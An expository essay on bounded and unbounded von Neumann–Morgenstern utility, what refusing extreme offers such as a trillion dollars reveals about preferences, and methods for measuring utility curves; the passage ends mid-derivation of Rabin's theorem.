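# Comparing the sizes of unbounded utilities, and what extreme offers reveal about preferences

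## Utility scales and what makes a utility function unbounded

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose under uncertainty and to state how a rational person would choose. Some utility functions have a ceiling and others rise without limit. This difference hardly affects everyday choices, but it matters a great deal when someone offers an enormous prize.

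Suppose a stranger offers a woman a trillion dollars to leave her home town and never come back. How much her answer shows about her attachment to the town depends on what the money is worth to her. An onlooker may conclude that she cares little for the town if she accepts, or that she loves it beyond measure if she refuses, but either conclusion assumes a value for the trillion dollars without stating it. If a few million would buy nearly everything she wants, a trillion is worth hardly more to her, and refusing it shows hardly more attachment than refusing the few million would. If her utility keeps rising substantially as the sum grows to a trillion, the same refusal shows far more. We therefore first need to explain what it means for an outcome to have a utility of a certain size.

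### From preferences to numbers

Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that the sizes of utilities meant anything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, sets out their reasoning. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order of preference, and the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order just as well as 100, 0 and −8. On this view utility is ordinal, meaning that only the ranking of the numbers matters.

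A ranking of outcomes is not enough to settle a choice between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now better. The better choice changes because the middle outcome has moved from halfway between the worst and the best to a third of the way up, and the 40 per cent chance of the best outcome is less than a half but more than a third.

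Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty contain this extra information. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. They began with an agent's preferences among gambles with known probabilities, counting a sure outcome as a gamble with one prize, and asked what those preferences must be like for a utility function to exist. The textbook lists five conditions, or axioms:

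- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and indifference carries over in the same way.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.
- Independence: if X is at least as good as Y, then a chance of X is at least as good as the same chance of Y, provided that both gambles otherwise lead to the same third prize.
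- Reduction: two gambles that give the same prizes with the same overall probabilities are equally good, however many stages they have.

An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected u. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, states the theorem for gambles with finitely many possible prizes. The theorem assumes no structure on the set of outcomes, so the prizes can be anything.

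Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, objects to independence with an example of two lotteries that offer the same chance of a week in Hawaii, where the second also gives every loser a free magazine. Under the axiom, anyone who likes the magazine must prefer the second lottery, but Lehmann sees nothing irrational in a buyer who thinks only of Hawaii and is indifferent. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a different objection, in which a parent who does not mind which of two children gets a car may still prefer to toss a coin for it because a toss is fair. The post resolves this by counting "wins the car by a fair toss" as a separate outcome. An agent whose preferences really do violate the axiom has no utility function of this kind, so what follows applies only to agents who satisfy it.

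### Reading a utility from an indifference probability

The construction also yields a procedure for measurement, and *Utilities*, a chapter of an open textbook, works through it with an agent named Alice. She prefers A to B and B to C. Set the utility of C at 0 and that of A at 1; these two choices are arbitrary. Then offer her B for sure, or one ticket in a lottery of 100 tickets in which some win A and the rest win C. If she prefers B when 50 tickets win A, raise the number and ask again. Suppose she is indifferent at 75. The two options then have equal expected utility:

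u(B) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

With C at 0 and A at 8, the same answer from Alice would have put B at 6.

The same method assigns utilities to outcomes better than A or worse than C. If a prize D is better than A, and a probability x of D, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as A for sure, then x · u(D) = 1, so u(D) = 1/x. A very large utility therefore corresponds to a very small x. If an outcome E is worse than C, and a probability p of A, with E otherwise, is exactly as good as C, then u(E) = −p/(1 − p), which is −9 when p is 0.9. One unit on a scale fixed in this way is called a util. A trillion dollars is worth 1,000 utils to the woman in the example if she is indifferent between A for sure and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the trillion, with C otherwise.

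How much freedom do Alice's preferences leave in the numbers? Suppose that some other function v represents the same preferences. Because she is indifferent between B and the lottery, v must satisfy

v(B) = 0.75 · v(A) + 0.25 · v(C) = v(C) + 0.75 · [v(A) − v(C)]

The same reasoning applies to every other outcome, including those better than A or worse than C, as Hosoya shows case by case. So v = a·u + b, where a = v(A) − v(C), which is positive, and b = v(C). Conversely, multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding b does the same to every expected utility, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. The functions that represent the same preferences as u are therefore exactly those of the form a·u + b with a positive.

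Temperature works the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call the second temperature twice the first. But equal differences stay equal, since the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are both 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Likewise, saying that an outcome has utility 500 means nothing until someone names the two reference outcomes, and the ratio of two utilities depends on where the zero is. Ratios of utility differences are the same on every scale, because subtraction removes b and division removes a.

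"Twice as good" therefore makes sense only relative to a starting point. Starting from C, the gain from getting D is twice the gain from getting A when u(D) − u(C) is twice u(A) − u(C). The agent is then indifferent between A for sure and a half chance of D with C otherwise. A gain three times as large corresponds to a one-third chance, and so on. A different starting point can give a different ratio. If C, A and D have utilities 0, 1 and 2, then starting from an outcome with utility −1, the gains from A and D are 2 and 3, so D is only one and a half times as good.

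A utility function already reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If someone will not give up $100 for a 10 per cent chance of $1,000, their utility for $100 exceeds a tenth of their utility for $1,000 plus nine tenths of their utility for nothing. *VNM expected utility theory* treats such a function as describing decisions, not well-being, and philosophers and economists dispute whether differences in utility also measure strength of preference.

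### Bounded, unbounded and infinite utility

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two finite limits. It is unbounded above if, for every number, some outcome has a higher utility, and unbounded below if, for every number, some outcome has a lower one. A finite list of outcomes always has a best and a worst member, so a utility function can be unbounded only if there are infinitely many outcomes. Sums of money and lengths of life meet this condition because they can, at least in principle, increase without limit. Hosoya observes that the square root and the logarithm, both natural choices for a utility function on such a range, are unbounded. The table compares them with a bounded function for a person who starts with nothing and receives x dollars.

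| Utility of x dollars | Utility of $1 million | Utility of $1 trillion | Prize that makes a one-in-a-million chance as good as a sure $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $10^18 |
| log₁₀(1 + x) | about 6 | about 12 | a sum with about six million digits |
| x/(x + 1,000,000) | 0.5 | 0.999999 | none |

Each row has its own unit, so utilities can be compared only within a row. Under the square root function, a trillion dollars is a thousand times as good as a million. Under both the logarithm and the bounded function, it is about twice as good, even though the logarithm has no upper limit and the bounded function never reaches 1. We therefore cannot tell from a person's attitude to those two sums whether her utility is bounded.

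The last column shows how bounded and unbounded functions differ. Take any outcome C, any better outcome A, and any probability p above zero, however small. If utility is unbounded above, some prize has a utility greater than u(C) + [u(A) − u(C)]/p. A chance p of that prize, with C otherwise, has a higher expected utility than A, so the agent gives up the sure gain. If the sure gain is one util and the chance is one in a million, any prize more than a million utils better than C is enough. A bounded function doesn't guarantee that such a prize exists. If no outcome is more than 10 utils better than C, no prize can persuade the agent to exchange a sure gain of one util for a chance smaller than one in ten. The person in the table's last row keeps the sure million rather than take an even chance of any sum, however large.

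In Lehmann's summary, the economist Robert Aumann objected that if utility is unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, there is a prize so good that it would be better to gamble on it, and die if you lose, than to have a long and happy life.

An unbounded utility function still gives every outcome a finite utility, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. Infinite utility describes a different pattern of preference. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* illustrates it with a patient who will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which leads either to a long and happy life or to death on the table. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms imply that she is indifferent at exactly one chance of success and should decline the operation at any lower chance. A patient who would choose the operation at any chance above zero has no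 such threshold, so she violates the continuity axiom. No finite utility for the long life can represent her preference, but an infinite one can, because any positive fraction of it exceeds every finite utility. Pascal's wager has the same structure, with eternal bliss in place of the long life.

If utility is unbounded above, then for every positive probability some prize is good enough to justify the gamble, but each prize stops justifying it when the probability is low enough. If utility is infinite, some single prize justifies the gamble at every positive probability. Neither condition implies the other. Lehmann notes that a long and happy life could have infinite utility and also be the best possible outcome, in which case Aumann's objection would not apply because there would be nothing better to gamble for.

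On the harshest reading of the continuity axiom in *VNM expected utility theory*, a person who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some tiny probability of immortality to get the green pair. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the axiom, but not to doubt that utility is unbounded, since an unbounded function satisfies the axiom.

Unbounded utility does conflict with a stronger condition that goes by the same name. Hosoya proves this with a sequence of gambles. The first gives a half chance of a prize, the second a quarter chance of a better one, the third an eighth chance of a better one still, and so on, with C otherwise. If utility is unbounded above, the prizes can be good enough that every gamble is preferred to A. But the chance of winning a prize shrinks towards zero, so the gambles approach C for sure, which is worse than A. Anyone who requires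 preferences to be preserved in the limit must therefore accept bounded utility. Hosoya instead imposes the condition only within each of a series of growing sets of outcomes, which allows the square root and the logarithm.

These gambles all have finitely many prizes, so their expected utilities are finite. If a gamble has infinitely many prizes, an unbounded utility function can give it an infinite expected utility even though each prize has finite utility. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2^n utils with probability 1/2^n for every whole number n from 1 up. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded from such problems that unbounded utilities are irrational.

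### What rescaling can and cannot do

The unit of utility is arbitrary, but no change of unit or scale can put a ceiling on an unbounded function. By the uniqueness result, every function that represents the same preferences over gambles has the form a·u + b with a positive, and if u has no upper limit, neither does a·u + b. Dividing all utilities by a billion only means that a prize needs a billion times as much utility, in the old units, to reach the same figure.

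Applying a function that flattens out can put a ceiling on utilities, but it can also change preferences between gambles. If utilities start at zero, replacing each utility u with u/(1 + u) keeps them all below 1 and preserves the ranking of sure outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of the best or worst outcome has an expected utility of 1.5, which is better than getting the middle outcome for sure. The new utilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the same gamble has an expected utility of 0.375, less than the 0.5 from the sure outcome. The new function therefore describes a more cautious agent who ranks sure outcomes in the same order.

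Choosing a scale with fixed ends therefore affects more than notation. *Utilities* mentions that we would get an absolute scale by adding the assumption that utilities start at 0 and go no higher than 100. If an agent ranks gambles by their expected utility on this scale, the agent must prefer a sure outcome worth 1 util to any gamble that offers a less than 1 in 100 chance of a prize, however good, and the worst outcome otherwise.

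## What accepting or refusing a single offer shows

Suppose the woman in the example turns down the trillion dollars and stays in her home town. If she believed the offer and chose by expected utility, then leaving would have lowered her utility by at least as much as the money would have raised it. Her refusal doesn't show how large either amount is.

### The inequality behind an offer

Many offers give only a chance of the prize, so the general case needs a probability. Let S be the outcome in which the agent refuses and keeps things as they are. Let T be the outcome in which she meets the terms of the offer and gets nothing, and let T + x be the outcome in which she meets the terms and gets a prize of size x. Her cost and her gain are then

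c = u(S) − u(T)

g(x) = u(T + x) − u(T)

If p is the probability that she gets the prize after meeting the terms, accepting has an expected utility of u(T) + p·g(x), and refusing has a utility of u(T) + c. An onlooker who sees her choice can therefore infer one of two things:

- if she accepts, c ≤ p·g(x);
- if she refuses, c ≥ p·g(x).

The growth model, g, gives the utility that each amount of the good would add for someone who has already met the terms. Meeting the terms can change how much the good is worth to that person. If the woman mainly wants money to buy a house near her friends, a trillion dollars is worth less to her once she has left than it would be at home, and her answer depends on its value after she leaves.

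Each choice gives one inequality in three unknowns. If someone accepts a cost for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a prize, the cost is at most a hundredth of the gain. A cost of 1 util and a gain of 100 fit this, but so do a cost of 1,000 and a gain of 100,000. Changing the unit of utility multiplies the cost and the gain by the same number, so the choice only limits their ratio. We can't say how large the cost is until we compare it with something else, such as the utility of one more dollar.

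People usually take the value of the prize for granted and draw a conclusion about the cost, but the inference can also go the other way. The economists Alaoui and Penta give the example of someone who prefers $1 billion for sure to an even chance of $2 billion or nothing. The cost of taking this gamble is the utility of the sure billion, and p is one half, so refusing shows that $2 billion adds at most twice as much utility as $1 billion, which means the second billion adds no more than the first. They mention the natural explanation that what we could buy with the first billion is worth much more to us than what we could buy with the second, but the inequality holds whether or not this is right. We can learn something about the growth model from it because the cost and the prize are both sums of money.

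### What changes as the prize grows

If someone pays a penny for a promise of a trillion dollars, she shows only that the promise is worth at least a penny to her. Even if she values every dollar equally, she could accept the offer while thinking that the chance of being paid is one in a hundred trillion, so her choice is no evidence that she is greedy or gullible.

Suppose a man agrees never to see his brother again in return for an enormous sum. His acceptance shows that the loss lowers his utility by at most p·g(x). If g is unbounded, this upper limit rises without end as the sum grows, so we learn almost nothing about how much he cares for his brother from his accepting a large enough offer. We would learn far more if he accepted $500. If g never exceeds some number G, the limit never exceeds p·G. His acceptance of even the largest sum then shows that his brother matters less to him than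 everything money could add to his life.

If he refuses, the strength of his objection is at least p·g(x). If g is unbounded, this lower limit rises without end as x grows, so refusing a large enough sum shows an objection as strong as we like. If g is bounded, the lower limit levels off at p·G, so raising an already large offer hardly changes what a refusal shows. A refusal is therefore evidence of a strong objection only if we know that g(x) is large, which a large x doesn't guarantee.

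Several choices can put upper and lower bounds on the cost. If he refuses a sure $1 million and accepts a sure $2 million, the cost lies between g($1 million) and g($2 million). The largest sum he refuses and the smallest sum he accepts give the narrowest range. A single extreme offer gives only one bound, which may be very far from the true cost.

### Refusing a trillion dollars

To put numbers on the woman's refusal, suppose she has $100,000, the trillion dollars is certain, and money is worth the same to her wherever she lives. Let one unit of utility be the value to her of one more dollar at her present wealth. Then g(x) is close to x for small sums under any smooth growth model, and the models differ only in how quickly further dollars lose value.

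If utility is linear, each extra dollar adds the same utility, so g(x) = x. Her refusal then implies that leaving itself would lower her utility by at least 1 trillion units.

If utility is logarithmic in wealth, then g(x) = 100,000 × ln(1 + x/100,000). A trillion dollars multiplies her wealth by 10,000,001. The natural logarithm of that number is about 16.118, so the gain is about 1,611,800 units.

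The function x/(x + 100,000) never reaches 1. Its slope at zero is 1/100,000, so we multiply the function by 100,000 to make the first dollar worth one unit. The gain from a trillion dollars is then 100,000 × 0.9999999, or about 99,999.99 units.

These figures are not sums she would pay to stay, since she has only $100,000. If the same functions also apply when she loses money, the last column of the table gives the loss that would be as bad as gaining a trillion dollars would be good.

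| Growth model | Gain from $1 million | Gain from $1 trillion | Equally large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | none: losing everything costs only 100,000 |
| Logarithmic in wealth | about 240,000 | about 1,610,000 | all but one cent of her $100,000 |
| 100,000 × x/(x + 100,000) | about 91,000 | just under 100,000 | $50,000 |

If utility is linear, her refusal shows that leaving would be at least ten million times as bad as losing all her money. If it is logarithmic, leaving would be at least as bad as having only one cent left. Under the bounded function, leaving would be at least as bad as losing half her savings, and many people would give up that much to stay near their family. So the same refusal can come from an extraordinary attachment to the town or from a common one.

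If she accepts, leaving the town is at most as bad for her as gaining a trillion dollars is good. With linear utility, this rules out almost nothing, because hardly anyone would have suspected that leaving a town lowers her utility by more than a trillion units. With the bounded function, it shows that leaving is at most as bad as losing $50,000. Someone who thinks she has little use for great wealth should therefore learn more from her acceptance than someone who thinks she values every dollar equally.

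The table also shows how much more we learn if she refuses a trillion dollars instead of a million. The lower limit on the cost is a million times higher if utility is linear, between six and seven times higher if it is logarithmic, and only a tenth higher under the bounded function. She would have to refuse a sum with more than four million digits to show a cost of 1 trillion units under the logarithm, and no refusal could show it under the bounded function.

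If an agent's utility grows slowly, someone can still try to make an offer attractive by raising it further. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a thought experiment in which a powerful being called Omega offers longer and longer lives, the numbers become so large that even an agent with logarithmic utility is supposed to have no reason to refuse. Raising the offer can work for any unbounded utility function if the agent believes the offer, but an agent with bounded utility can still be justified in refusing.

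All these figures assume she is sure of being paid. If she thinks the chance is one in a thousand, we must divide each figure by a thousand, and under the bounded function her refusal shows a loss of only about 100 units.

### Refusing every amount

People sometimes say that they would not do something for any amount of money. Suppose that this is literally true of someone, and that she gives the same positive probability p to receiving the prize, however large it is. Then c ≥ p·g(x) for every x, and dividing by p gives

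g(x) ≤ c/p for every x.

If c is finite, g therefore has an upper limit. Refusing every amount can't come from a finite cost and an unbounded g if p is fixed and the agent follows expected utility. There are several other possible explanations:

- The gain from the prize is bounded, and p times its upper limit is no more than the cost. Modest choices can support a growth model of this kind. *Rabin's Paradox*, a post about people who refuse small favourable bets, considers someone who at every level of wealth refuses to risk $100 to win $110. If each extra dollar loses value at the rate that these refusals suggest, even a billion dollars adds very little utility.
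- The cost is infinite, or it has lexical priority, which means that she considers money only when two options are equally good in the respect that matters most to her. Like the patient who would choose an operation at any chance of success, she then violates the continuity axiom.
- She doesn't really give every offer the same probability. If she thinks that larger prizes are less likely to arrive, p·g(x) can stay below c even though g is unbounded.
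- She follows a rule other than expected utility. She may ignore very small probabilities, for instance, or she may have promised never to leave and regard the promise as settling the matter.

Ignoring small probabilities explains why someone might refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of a fortune, but not why she would refuse a guaranteed fortune. A rule that only replaces the probability with a smaller positive number doesn't explain refusal either, since a large enough prize makes up for the reduction.

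A bounded gain is also compatible with an unbounded utility of money. The woman's utility might rise without limit as her wealth grows if she stays at home, but level off if she has to live elsewhere. She would then refuse any sum offered for leaving, yet accept any risk of losing her savings for a large enough prize that she could enjoy at home. Her refusals show only that money can't add enough utility once she has left.

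A person might refuse every sum of money to leave her town for good because the loss would be infinite, or because the loss is finite but her gain from money is bounded and never makes up for it. An offer with only a small risk of that loss distinguishes the two cases. Suppose someone offers her $1,000 to take a trip on which there is a tiny chance q that she can never return. If never returning is a finite loss, she accepts once q is small enough, because q times the loss is then less than her gain from the $1,000. If the loss is infinite, she refuses at every q above zero. So if she would not move away for any sum but readily takes the trip, she gives the town a finite value.

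No one can observe a person refusing every amount, because any record of refusals stops at some largest sum. Any such record can be explained by a finite loss of utility from accepting, even if the utility of money grows without bound. If a person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility refuses every offer up to a sure $1 trillion, we can conclude only that accepting would lose her at least 1.6 million units of utility. To conclude that no larger sum would persuade her, we need other evidence, such as her own statement or what we know about her reasons.

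### Offers of goods and offers of utils

The offers so far have been of goods such as dollars or years of life, and each left open how much utility the good would add. Some thought experiments instead offer an amount of utility, such as 10^100 utils. This assumes how much utility the offer would add, which is the question that growth models are meant to answer.

A gain is worth 10^100 utils to an agent if a 1 in 10^100 chance of it is as good to her as one util for sure. So if someone really can offer her a one-in-a-million chance of such a gain in exchange for 1,000 utils, it follows from the description that she prefers to accept. If she refuses, she doubts the probability, or the prize isn't worth 10^100 utils to her, or expected utility doesn't describe her choices. We therefore can't learn from her answer how much she values any particular thing.

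The offer also presupposes that such a prize exists. If no outcome is more than 50 utils better for her than what she has now, nobody can give her 10^100 utils, just as nobody can raise a probability above 1. The impossibility of the prize is no evidence that her preferences are inconsistent.

Sometimes "utils" refers to units of happiness or of moral value. The offer is then of a good again, and we need a growth model for that good. An agent could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still refuse an even chance of tripling her happiness or losing it all, because her utility might rise more slowly than her happiness.

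### Is getting 10^100 utils well defined?

In an exchange prompted by *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post in favour of bounded utility, the writer considers a stranger who asks for $5 and threatens to create an enormous number of suffering people if he doesn't get it. The writer's utility grows more slowly than the number of people, so the enormous number makes the threat little worse, and the writer suggests stating the threat in utils instead. A reader had similarly argued that limiting the value of extra people keeps an agent from paying someone who promises to create a vast number of happy copies of a person, but not someone who promises to create one copy and give her a vast number of utils.

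The writer replies that getting so many utils doesn't seem well defined. When the writer imagines an ideal world and tries to improve it, the improvements get smaller and seem to approach an optimum. For someone whose utility was the number of paper clips in the universe, each additional paper clip would improve the world by the same amount. The writer allows that some people's values may have this structure.

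The amount is defined by an indifference probability, but the writer's reflection calls into question whether any outcome is that good. The fact that improvements keep getting smaller doesn't settle this. If successive improvements are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 utils, and so on, the total never reaches 2. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but the total eventually exceeds any given number. Logarithmic utility grows in the second way.

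It is more useful to ask whether the writer considers some outcome so good that no prize would persuade them to exchange it for a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of a fixed worse outcome C. If such an outcome exists, every other outcome is at most twice as far above C as that one, so utility is bounded above. If none exists, then for every outcome better than C there is another more than twice as far above C, so utility is unbounded above.

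One commenter asked why additional happy lives or days of happiness should add less and less utility, other than to avoid problems with tiny probabilities. The commenter had first written that units of utility become less valuable, but the writer objected that utility is the unit of value and so cannot diminish in value. The commenter agreed that the wording was wrong and that the question was about goods.

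The same commenter proposed keeping unbounded utility for sure outcomes while discounting small probabilities. Saving a billion lives for certain could then be 1,000 times as good as saving a million, while a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion would be worth almost nothing. This lets someone refuse extreme gambles without limiting how large value can be. But calling a gain "10^100 utils" can no longer mean that a 1 in 10^100 chance of it is as good as one util for sure, so anyone who offers such a gain has to explain what else the number means.

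Another objection in the comments is about where the upper limit would be. If it is low enough to matter in practice, the agent seems insensitive to the difference between large and very large benefits. If it is astronomically high, we can't distinguish it in practice from having no limit. The writer places it above their hopes for humanity, though not wildly above, and says that the post isn't meant to be practical. A very high limit doesn't affect ordinary choices, but it lets the agent refuse extreme offers when the chance of the prize is small enough.

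Another reply defends unbounded utility by limiting the probabilities. Suppose that each planet is worth one util, and that the probability that exactly n planets exist is 1/2^n. Utility has no upper limit, but the expected number of planets is only 2. In this example, 10^100 utils has a clear meaning, namely 10^100 planets. The agent can still refuse an offer of many planets, because she thinks that they almost certainly don't exist. The chance that there are even 100 planets is 1 in 2^99, so an offer of 100 planets has an expected value of less than 10^−27 utils. In the discussion, someone objected that this requires a strange prior (a set of initial probabilities) that penalises large things and large numbers.

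The post also relies on Vann McGee's argument that an agent with unbounded utility can accept each of an infinite series of bets and be certain to lose overall. A commenter compared this with the infinite sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − …. Grouping the terms as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + … gives 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit, while −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + … gives −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which falls without limit. Mathematicians conclude that some series have no sum, not that there is a largest whole number. The comparison is a reason not to infer from McGee's argument alone that utility is bounded. It doesn't show that anyone's utility is unbounded, because numbers can increase without limit even if the value of outcomes to a person does not.

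The same commenter worried that an agent near the maximum would care less and less about anything new until it reached "utility death" and stopped caring. This treats utility as a measure of enjoyment or interest, but a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function describes choices between gambles. A person near her upper limit could enjoy each new day as much as the last and still want more days, but to get them she would accept only a very small risk to what she already has.

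## Measuring how utility grows with the amount offered

The woman who turned down a trillion dollars may have an extraordinary attachment to her town or a common one, depending on which growth model describes her. To find that model, we have to ask her about gambles on many different sums and fit a curve to her answers. Having her rate each sum from 0 to 100 would be easier, but Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that even someone who follows expected utility has no reason to give ratings that match her utilities. Her ratings might only put the sums in the same order as her utilities do.

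### The standard gamble

We measured Alice's utility for B with the standard gamble. To trace how utility grows with money, we repeat the procedure for many sums, with $0 and $1 million as the reference outcomes. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $10,000 and a 10 per cent chance of the million, and that the corresponding chances for $90,000 and $250,000 are 30 and 50 per cent. Her utilities for the three sums are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which fit the curve √x/1,000, where x is the sum in dollars.

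A related method fixes the probability and varies the sure sum instead. Both methods rely on people weighting outcomes by their stated probabilities, but many people give a 10 per cent chance more or less than a tenth of the weight they give a certainty. The distortion is strongest for probabilities near 0 and 1, and people tend to give extra weight to a sure outcome. Someone who prefers the sure $10,000 only because it is sure will therefore seem to value large sums less than she really does.

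The analyst also has to choose the top outcome before starting. If the top outcome is $1 trillion, someone with square root utility is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the trillion, and between a sure $10,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance. So widening the range forces the respondent to judge very small probabilities, which people handle badly.

### The trade-off method

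Wakker and Deneffe's alternative compares two gambles without using the size of any probability. Suppose an investor's return depends on which of two candidates wins an election. If candidate 1 wins, an ordinary investment pays $400 and a new one pays $100. If candidate 2 wins, the ordinary investment pays $10,000 and the new one pays Y. The analyst asks the investor what value of Y would make her indifferent between the two investments, and she answers $13,225.

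The analyst now replaces the $10,000 with $13,225, keeps the $400 and the $100, and asks again. She answers $16,900. When the analyst then replaces the $13,225 with $16,900, she answers $21,025.

Let q be the probability she gives to candidate 2 winning. Her first answer means that

q·u(13,225) + (1 − q)·u(100) = q·u(10,000) + (1 − q)·u(400)

which we can rearrange as

q·[u(13,225) − u(10,000)] = (1 − q)·[u(400) − u(100)]

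Her second answer gives

q·[u(16,900) − u(13,225)] = (1 − q)·[u(400) − u(100)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from $10,000 to $13,225 adds as much utility as the step from $13,225 to $16,900. The third answer adds another equal step, so the four sums are equally spaced in utility, although the dollar gaps between them grow from $3,225 to $3,675 to $4,125. Each extra dollar is therefore worth less to her than the one before. Neither she nor the analyst needed to know q, as long as it was above zero and the same in every question.

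For the same reason, distorted probabilities don't invalidate the measurement. Suppose she thinks the candidates are equally likely but chooses as if candidate 2 had only a 40 per cent chance. Then 0.4 replaces q in both equations and drops out in the same way. The distortion changes how far apart the sums are, but they remain equally spaced in utility.

A method that relies on the stated probability gives the wrong result for the same person. Her answers fit u(x) = √x, so the four sums have utilities of 100, 115, 130 and 145, and $13,225 is halfway in utility between $10,000 and $16,900. If we offer her an even chance of $10,000 or $16,900, she again gives the better prize a weight of 0.4, so the gamble has a utility of 112, the same as a sure $12,544. An analyst who assumed that she weighted the two prizes equally would conclude that $12,544 is the halfway point and that the utility of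 extra money declines faster for her than it does.

In some theories of choice, the weight a person gives to an event depends on whether it brings the better or worse prize in the gamble. The trade-off method still works under these theories if the two reference amounts are both smaller, or both larger, than every sum in the sequence. One of these theories, cumulative prospect theory, also treats gains and losses differently, so the sequence must not mix the two.

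### What the two methods found

Wakker and Deneffe tried their method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. With one disease, they would live 5 more years after the common operation or 2 after the new one. With the other, they would live 6 more years after the common operation or Y after the new one. Participants were not told the exact probability for someone of their own age. The analysis included 41 of them.

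Their average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The last step, of 8.4 years, therefore added about as much utility as the first, of 5.3 years. Twenty people also answered standard gambles, with 6 years as the worst outcome and the last number in their own sequence as the best.

| Average years of life | Utility from the trade-off method | Average probability in the standard gamble |
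|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 (fixed) |
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.535 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.698 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 31.5 | 1 | 1 (fixed) |

If everyone had followed expected utility without error, the last two columns would match. Instead, people needed better than an even chance of the longest life before they would give up a sure 11 years or so. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people overvalued the sure outcome, and that having to answer with a probability made them pay more attention to the risk. The mismatch alone doesn't prove the trade-off figures correct, but those figures don't depend on how people weigh probabilities. However, each trade-off answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects every later step.

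In a second experiment, the prizes were imaginary investment returns. The sequence began at 100,000 German marks for researchers in finance and 100,000 Dutch guilders for economics students. After four steps it had reached an average of about 709,000 marks and 1.13 million guilders, or roughly $450,000 and $650,000 at the exchange rates of the time. Utility curved about as much for money as for years of life. People had seemed far more cautious about years of life than about money in the standard gamble, so most of that extra caution apparently came from how they reacted to the probabilities.

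### Beyond the measured range

Both methods give utilities only for amounts between the smallest and the largest in the questions. Suppose we have measured someone's utility for every sum up to $1 million, without any error, and found that it is √x. Two of the many ways to continue the curve are

- u(x) = √x for every sum, which is unbounded;
- v(x) = √x up to $1 million and 1,500 − 500,000,000/x above it, which never reaches 1,500.

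The two pieces of v have the same value and slope at $1 million, so there is no sudden change to notice there.

| Sum | Utility under u | Utility under v |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $4 million | 2,000 | 1,375 |
| $100 million | 10,000 | 1,495 |
| $1 trillion | 1,000,000 | just under 1,500 |

Offer this person a 1 per cent chance of a trillion dollars in exchange for a sure $1 million. Under u the gamble has an expected utility of 10,000, ten times that of the sure million, so she takes it. Under v its expected utility is less than 15, so she refuses, and she would refuse any prize, however large, if her chance of winning it were below two-thirds. Yet u and v predict the same answer to every question about sums up to $1 million, so neither more questions in that range nor more careful answers would show which function describes her.

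The trade-off method shows what we would need to observe to find out whether utility is bounded above. Each step in a sequence adds the same amount of utility. If utility is bounded above, only finitely many steps fit below the bound, so eventually no sum is large enough to make the person indifferent. If utility is continuous and unbounded above, some larger sum always provides the next step. A sequence that continues past a thousand steps therefore shows that any bound is higher than those steps reach, but it doesn't rule out a bound.

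A sequence that stops is also hard to interpret. The analysis of the life-duration experiment left out four people because no number of years would have made them indifferent in the last question, which allowed answers only up to 100 years. Wakker and Deneffe attributed this to the limited length of human life. These people's utility may still have been rising at the 100-year limit.

### What small refusals imply about large prizes

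Extending a fitted curve to sums that nobody has tested is guesswork. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin published a theorem in *Econometrica* that applies to enormous sums without assuming any particular curve. It concerns risk-averse expected-utility agents, for whom no dollar adds more utility than the one before it. If such an agent, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

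Write u(w) for her utility at wealth w, and u′(w) for her marginal utility, which is what one more dollar adds at that wealth. Refusing the small bet means that

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

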